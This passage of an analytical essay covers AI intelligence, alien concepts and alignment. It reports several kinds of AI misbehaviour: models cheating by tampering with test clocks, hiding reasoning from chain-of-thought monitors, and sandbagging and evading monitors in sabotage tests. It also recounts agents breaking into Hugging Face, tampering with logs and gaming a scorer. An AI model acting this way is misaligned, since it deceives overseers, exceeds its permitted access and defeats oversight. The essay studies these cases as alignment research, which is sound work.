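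Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that tests of AI shape what models appear to be, rather than just recording it. The two scores are a good example, if the emphasis is on "appear". The foundation's choice of harness changed which system it was testing and what that system could do, but after that nobody could decide how many games the system would win.

ARC-AGI-3 also contains a human standard that no harness can remove. Players who don't know the aim have to guess it, and the designers built the games so that people would guess correctly. A player with no interest in reaching exits might learn exactly how every object in a game behaves, but it would get a very low score if it never reached the exit.

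### When a success counts as cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by their *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The unit of measurement is therefore based on human performance, but METR also has to decide which attempts succeeded.

Suppose the task is to make a slow program run faster, and an automatic test times the result. A model could rewrite the program, or it could tamper with the clock. Both attempts pass the test, but almost anyone would call the second one cheating. Imagine that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It does four of them properly, cheats on three and fails three. There are at least three ways to calculate its success rate:

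- If cheating counts as failure, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.
- If the attempts that involved cheating don't count at all, the rate is 4/7, or 57%.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7/10, or 70%.

The model's time horizon is below 20 hours on the first calculation and above 20 hours on the others.

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The most lenient count gave a figure more than 23 times as long as the strictest. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The results therefore don't show that the model could do 270 hours of human work. But the gap is too large to ignore, and better tasks alone wouldn't show which way of counting is right.

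Tampering with the clock is cheating because the people who set the task wanted a faster program. The automatic test doesn't check whether the program is actually faster; if it did, the trick would fail. AlphaZero could not cheat in this way because the rules of chess fully define winning, so even a strange winning move is a good move. Most tasks have unwritten rules that people fill in from a shared understanding of what the task is for. Doing a task as its author meant it therefore requires meeting a human standard, even if the task has nothing to do with human beings.

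Counting cheating as failure is a good standard for someone who wants to use the model for work, since she would get no benefit from the altered clock. Someone who wants to know how much a model could achieve against people's wishes has a reason to count at least some of the cheating as success, because finding a flaw in a test can take considerable skill. METR's three figures can all be useful, but for different questions.

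### What people can check

People can judge some achievements without sharing the concepts behind them. The data-mining program that Cappelen and Dever imagine uses a factor that nobody can describe, but it could still list the towns where it expects lifespans to fall next year. If it were right about town after town where human experts were wrong, we would have good evidence that it had found something. The same is true of a win at chess or a formal proof, which people can recognize without understanding how it was achieved. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language so exact that a simple program can check every step, and it will accept a sound proof with a million steps even if nobody can see why the proof works.

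In all these cases, people have to understand the result, even if they don't understand how the machine reached it. They need to know what a town is and when a king is in checkmate. For a formal proof, they need to confirm that the formula being proved expresses the theorem they care about, since the checker will also accept a valid proof of something else. Legg and Hutter take a similar view of their measure, replying to Searle's Chinese room that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. So these checks can show that a machine is good at something, but not whether its internal states mean anything or what they mean.

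People want many things from an intelligent machine that no simple program can test for, such as fair summaries, questions worth asking and explanations that make a subject clearer. Judging these requires a view about what matters, and a machine with different interests could disagree with us without being wrong about any fact. If it wrote a history of Europe that was mostly about soil, we might not know whether it was a bad history or a good one for a reader unlike us.

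It is also hard to learn a machine's own standards by asking it. In 2022 Johnson asked LaMDA, a language model from Google, about the importance of family. Its answers changed depending on whether the question used the word "important", "not important" or "unimportant". A person who answered like that would seem to have no settled opinion, but the wording may have affected the model's answers without revealing much about any opinion it might have. This could be another case where the format of a test interferes with what it is meant to measure.

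Success is better evidence than failure when a machine may not share our purposes. If it keeps winning or predicting correctly in new situations, it has the ability, whatever it is thinking. If it keeps losing, it may lack the ability, the test may not suit it, or it may be trying to do something else. Animal psychologists face the same problem when a cat walks away from a puzzle box with food inside, because the cat may be unable to open the box or may not be hungry. They can try again with better food, but only because they already know a lot about what cats want.

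## Aligning a system whose concepts or purposes are its own

A cat that doesn't care about a psychologist's test can only walk away from the box. A very capable machine that didn't care about people's purposes could do far more damage, which is why researchers work on *alignment*, making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. If intelligence depended on human meaning, the problem might seem to solve itself:

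1. Nothing is intelligent unless it shares human concepts and practices.
2. Whatever shares human concepts and practices shares human values.
3. So a very intelligent machine would share human values.

The first premise is the constitution claim, and most of the arguments for it require only that a system have company or needs of some kind, which don't have to be human. The second premise is weaker still. A con artist understands trust, savings and old age as well as her victim does, and she needs that understanding to rob him. Davidson's principle of charity offers the best support for the premise, since he applied it to desires as well as beliefs, but someone can share nearly all of her neighbour's desires and still want to kill him.

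### Understanding without caring

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives a more careful version of the hope, based on reflection about goals rather than shared meaning. It examines an argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

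Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the all-round abilities that people have, but at a higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill in finding means to a given goal. People can decide that a goal is bad and give it up, so a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence should be able to do this too. A purely instrumental system, such as a chess program, operates only within the game, and it is hard to see how it would threaten anyone.

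Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they apparently also suppose that it could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the third.

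Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program could consider the claim that something else is better than winning without accepting it. An intelligent person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and her intelligence leads her to conclude that it isn't. Häggström takes "better", for this program, to mean "leading to more wins", so the program would judge the claim false.

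Häggström gives a similar account of changing goals. Suppose that a machine built to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard it will nearly always keep its present goal. In one exception, a more powerful machine threatens to smash every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine then switches because switching produces more paperclips.

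This reply works for a machine with one fixed goal that settles every comparison. Häggström admits that people may have no final goals, and a language model trained on thousands of different tasks may not have any either. A system with several loosely ranked aims could revise some of them in light of others, as people do. But nothing ensures that revising its own aims this way would lead it to adopt ours.

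Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could change such a machine's mind. Even if there are, they would protect people only if knowing them moved the machine to act. Kant believed that moral knowledge can motivate action by itself, and Hume denied it. The truths would also have to favour people. Müller and Cannon think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

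This means that intelligent machines are not guaranteed to be good, but it does not make them likely to be bad. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating the mere possibility of a hostile machine as evidence that one is probable. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

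### A law against harm

Caring about what people mean doesn't help a system that can't understand it. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. To obey it, a system needs the concepts of injury and harm. If all its concepts are alien, nobody can tell it what the law requires.

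They propose looking for a concept of the machine's that is suitably related to harm, rather than giving up on the law. People could check whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means. People could also consider what role the distinction between flourishing and failing to flourish plays for us, then look for something in the machine that plays a similar role.

Suppose a hospital's system sorts patients by a quantity that no doctor recognises. If training kept this quantity because it separated patients who recovered from patients who didn't, then what it represents depends partly on facts about human flourishing. That would be a promising sign, but a torturer's concept of pain also depends on those facts. So we can't tell how a system will use a concept just from finding that the concept is related to human flourishing.

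A near equivalent may also be good enough for conversation but not for a law, because a system that searches for the easiest plan that counts as harmless may tend to pick cases where the two concepts differ. Suppose its concept matches ours on 99.99% of a million plans, but it classes the other hundred as harmless when we would call them disastrous. If those hundred are the easiest because they ignore something people care about, the system will choose one of them.

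Cappelen and Dever say we have to settle whether a system's content is alien before we can think about alignment. This seems too strong, because some precautions, such as a locked door, work without any theory of what the system means.

### When the model of the world changes

A system might also start with the right concept and lose it. A system's ontology is the set of kinds and variables in which it models the world. If people define its goal in those terms and the system then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer apply to anything. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

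In an invented example, a public health system divides people into Well and Ill, and its goal gives one point for every well person and none for every ill one. It then learns about germs and adopts a model with three states: Clear, Carrier and Sick. Clear people count as well and sick people as ill, but the old goal doesn't define a score for carriers, who feel fine and may fall sick later.

De Blanc's approach was to match new states with old ones by probabilities, chosen so that things behave as similarly as possible in both models. If φ(o | s) is the degree to which the new state s counts as the old state o, the goal carries over as

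U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

In the old model, 10% of well people and 60% of ill people were ill a week later. Suppose 35% of carriers are ill a week later. That is halfway between the two rates, so under the best match a carrier is half well and half ill, and is worth 0.5 points. The system could instead match the states by what its old instruments recorded. They measured only temperature and registered every carrier as a well person, which makes a carrier worth a full point.

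Now the system can either cure 10 sick people or clear the infection from 25 carriers:

| How it matches carriers | Gain from curing 10 sick people | Gain from clearing 25 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| By what happens to them next | 10 | 25 × (1 − 0.5) = 12.5 |
| By what the old instruments recorded | 10 | 25 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

The better choice depends on the match, and the old goal doesn't determine which match is right. People face similar problems. Someone who promises to protect all the fish in a bay, and then learns that dolphins aren't fish, will probably keep protecting the dolphins because she remembers why she made the promise. A system that has only the score, without the reasons people had for choosing it, can't do this. A goal defined over a natural latent such as temperature would be safer, because any model that predicted equally well would still determine the latent's value. But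 nobody has shown that health or harm is a natural latent.

### The translator and the simulator

Even if the machine's new model is excellent, people may be unable to get at what it contains. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, set out the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the predictor's internal state may well register the theft, but people see a diamond. They might try to find out the truth as follows:

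1. They train a second network, the *reporter*, which receives the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"
2. They supply the correct answers in cases that they can judge for themselves.
3. Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs.
4. They then rely on the reporter in cases that they can't judge.

Training might produce a *direct translator*, which puts the information about the diamond in the predictor's state into words, or a *human simulator*, which outputs what a person watching the camera would believe.

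| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief took it in full view | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief took it and put up a picture | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people are right about what happened, so collecting more examples of that kind won't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the simpler reporter, but if the predictor's ontology is very different from ours, imitating a human observer could be simpler than translating it. They also considered favouring the faster reporter, since imitating a person takes computation, but a difficult translation does too. The problem is therefore worst when the machine's concepts are furthest from ours, and easier when the predictor has something like our concept of a diamond,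 because a translator then only has to find it.

In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then used probes to look for the right answer in the models' internal states. On a standard measure of how well a method separates true statements from false ones, their best probe closed 89% of the gap between the misleading questions and the ordinary ones. On harder questions than it was trained on, it closed 75%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew all the answers and had planted the mistakes themselves. Their task was closer to finding our concept of a diamond in the predictor than to translating a foreign concept.

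### Reading what a model writes

People can often learn why a language model did something by reading its chain of thought. This works best when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that monitoring was likely to work because the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. It also found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though they varied in quality and could fail or be fooled.

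A model can still leave important things out of its written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model often wrote openly about cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it went on cheating but often stopped writing about it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* recalls that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile".

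OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The testers found no sign that it hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text on other subjects. OpenAI takes this to suggest that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

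Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people asked the model to hide things. In other tests, OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. A model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. But if the flags came from monitors that read the model's reasoning, Astra could also have received fewer because it revealed less. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

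Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. This lets the model do more computation between words, as Coconut does when it reasons with vectors. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about the longer-term risk that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

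### Words that a model is ready to say

If a model writes less of its reasoning down, researchers can look for it inside. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way of finding internal states that a model could put into words, even if it never does. For each layer of the network, they calculated

J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer,

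where h_layer is the internal state at that layer and h_final is the state at the last layer, from which the model chooses a word. The derivative measures how a small change in the first alters the second, at the same point in the text or later. They averaged over a thousand texts to find what a state generally disposes the model to say, whatever the particular context. Multiplying a state by J, and then by the matrix that normally scores words, gives a ranked list of words. The method is called the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for J.

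When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" was high on this list just before the model named it. After they swapped the internal direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and they swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The verbalizable state determined what the model said and inferred about the language, but the model didn't need that state to write in it.

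A more general test supported the same conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active word directions at each point in the text, across a band of layers. The model could still classify sentences and pick out facts from a passage, but under the strongest suppression, its accuracy on problems that required combining two facts fell almost to zero. Suppression harmed its performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out the steps, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the missing states.

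Verbalizable states also make up little of a model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into the part that their word directions could capture and the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and for the model's activity as a whole, the share never exceeded 10%. Yet when they swapped only the verbalizable part of one concept for another's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

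Variance measures the size of the numbers inside a model, and large numbers can carry dull information. So having more than 90% of the variance outside the verbalizable part doesn't mean that more than 90% of the model's thoughts are hidden. Gurnee and colleagues examined features outside that part and found mostly low-level matters of syntax and bookkeeping. Routine skills also lie outside it. For example, a model can end its lines at about the right width without any number appearing on the list of words, though the numbers appear when someone asks how long the line is.

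The remainder could also include a harmful habit. If training rewarded the habit often enough, it might become as automatic as ending a line and never show up on the list. Gurnee and colleagues mention this as one reason not to rely on their method alone. Another is that the lens has directions only for single items in the model's vocabulary, so it breaks "prompt injection" into two words and may miss a concept that has no short name. They also found lists they couldn't interpret, which could be noise or something they failed to recognise.

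This last limit matters most for alien content, because a method that describes every state with human words can't easily show that a state has content no human word expresses. If a model had such a concept, the lens might return a jumble of loosely related words or miss the concept altogether. The results are good evidence that some of a model's flexible reasoning uses concepts people can name, but not that all of it does.

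The lens has already revealed ordinary concepts that a model left out of its writing. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were on the list although the model had written nothing like them. When the researchers suppressed those states, the model sometimes behaved worse, so it may have behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test.

### What the agents wanted

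Even a complete record of a system's reasoning might not settle what it was trying to do. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The motive seemed clear at first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

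METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies the risks of AI, then investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. In August METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports.

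The revised account fits the sequence of events better, since agents that already had a general way of cheating had less need of stolen solutions. But "to understand the scorer" is an incomplete explanation. The agents may have wanted to understand it in order to score well, or because they took a high score to be what the task required. Each of these aims would have led to much the same behaviour in July, just as plus and quus give the same answers to small sums, but they would lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. Researchers could test this by showing similar agents the scorer's code in a secure simulation and seeing whether they lost interest, or by telling them that nobody would score their work.

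The agents also probably didn't share a single motive. According to noze, 700 of about 1,200 agents took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the investigators' report posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reader's comment about an agent that refused to join in because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious. If the others ran on similar models, they probably had the concept of malice too. The records also need to be read with care, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

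Whatever the agents' aims were, they seem to have been familiar. People wrote the test and its scoring program, and students also try to find out how an examiner awards marks. The agents' purposes differed from those of the people who set the task, but they were not strange or independent of them. METR's June report describes the same pattern more generally. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

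METR has called for companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. That seems more useful than looking for one true motive in a transcript. A better scorer might fix an agent that wants high marks, but it would do little about an agent that wants power.

### Keeping concepts close to ours

One response to these problems is to build machines whose concepts match human ones from the start. Sunayana Rane and colleagues argued in 2023 that *concept alignment* has to come before alignment with values, because a machine that misjudges how people see a situation will also misjudge what they want. Suppose a machine watches a man with red-green colour blindness pick green tomatoes. If it doesn't account for his colour blindness, it may infer that he likes them unripe and keep buying them for him.

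If a machine's concepts were closer to human ones, it would be easier to state a law against harm, translate a predictor's knowledge and notice when something goes wrong. Some evidence suggests that closer concepts also make systems more reliable. In 2023 Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found that the ones that agreed most with people about which pictures were similar coped better with altered or unfamiliar images. But the models that agreed most and those that agreed least both did well at learning from a few examples, while those in between did worst. Concepts very unlike human ones can therefore help a machine, as AlphaZero's chess also suggests, and a developer who wants the best performance may not want to give them up.

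Matching concepts also doesn't solve the con artist's problem, because a system can have the concept of honesty and not apply it when it matters. Gurnee and colleagues tried to change this by interrupting Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it to write reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting it as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the internal directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose again to 0.22. So the training seems to have worked by getting the model to apply concepts it already had. They tested only 27 such cases, and it isn't known how widely the method works.

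### Repairing mismatches in conversation

People working together usually sort out misunderstandings as they notice them, rather than aligning all their concepts before they start. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) argues that people and AI systems should do the same. In its example, someone asks for a poster that is more appealing to a five-year-old. She imagines bold shapes and fewer words, while the system produces bright colours and cartoons, which also fit the request.

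If she only says "make it less childish", the system may change the colours when she objected to the amount of text. Subramonyam and colleagues therefore propose that the system state which features it considers relevant to the request, what values it gives them, how they depend on one another, and which matter most. She can then correct that interpretation instead of the poster, for example by adding that a child should understand the poster from across a room.

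Repairing mismatches through conversation requires only enough agreement for the task at hand, and it can handle differences that nobody foresaw. It suits the poster example, where the requester can see that the result is wrong, better than the vault example, where the person watching the camera has no reason to think anything needs repair. Subramonyam and colleagues also point out that a system's stated interpretation may not reveal its internal state. Like the human simulator, a model could state whatever interpretation the user would find sensible while working from another. Conversation can therefore repair a mismatch only if the system's stated interpretation has some connection with what it does.

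### Limiting what a system can do

People can take precautions with an AI system without understanding how it thinks, just as a bank can lock its vault without knowing how a burglar thinks. They can isolate the system from the internet, limit what it can spend, require a person's approval for certain actions and check results before using them. These measures apply whether the system's concepts are alien or ordinary.

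Limits can fail, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, where agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze. People setting a limit have to anticipate the ways around it, and a machine with unfamiliar concepts may find ways they would not think of. Limits also have to refer to something that people or instruments can detect. It is fairly easy to forbid a payment of more than £1,000, but "do no harm" requires someone to recognise harm when it happens. Tighter limits also make the system less useful, which gives its owners a reason to loosen them.

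After the incident, OpenAI strengthened its isolation of Astra and similar models, began monitoring all their activity, and required an alignment evaluation before any internal use. Combining limits with monitoring makes sense because each can catch some of what the other misses, provided they don't both fail for the same reason. Both could fail if a plan is so unfamiliar that the monitor can't recognise it and the people who set the limits didn't think of it.

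### Bargaining

People might still be able to trade with a system whose interests they can't change or fully understand, as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024. They described people and powerful AI systems with conflicting goals as being in a situation like the prisoner's dilemma, where each side has reason to strike first because it expects the other to. They proposed giving such systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. A system that could earn and keep property would have something to lose by fighting. The argument is about human safety, so it doesn't require the systems to have moral status.

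The arithmetic of a simple case shows what the proposal depends on. Suppose peaceful trade gains a machine g each year, and it values each year's gain at a fraction δ of the year before. Peace is then worth

g + δg + δ²g + … = g / (1 − δ).

If g is 6 and δ is 0.9, peace is worth 60, and a machine that expected to gain 50 from an attack would do better to trade. If g fell to 4, peace would be worth only 40 and the attack would be the better choice. g could fall if machines became able to do the work they had been paying people to do. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, since each can specialise in what it does relatively well. That is true, but the benefit may still be smaller than what the machine could gain by taking people's land and power stations.

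Rights could also help a hostile system gather resources, and people might find it hard to revoke those rights. It is unclear whether a contract with one copy of a model would bind a thousand others, or what a court could take away from a program that its owner can restore from a file. If nothing matters to a system, people cannot bargain with it.

Bargaining requires less shared meaning than the First Law does, since the parties can want entirely different things. But they must agree on what each has promised and how to tell whether it has kept the promise. A contract with a machine that had no concept of harm could still require it to deliver 10,000 tonnes of steel by June, if both sides meant the same thing by "steel" and "June".
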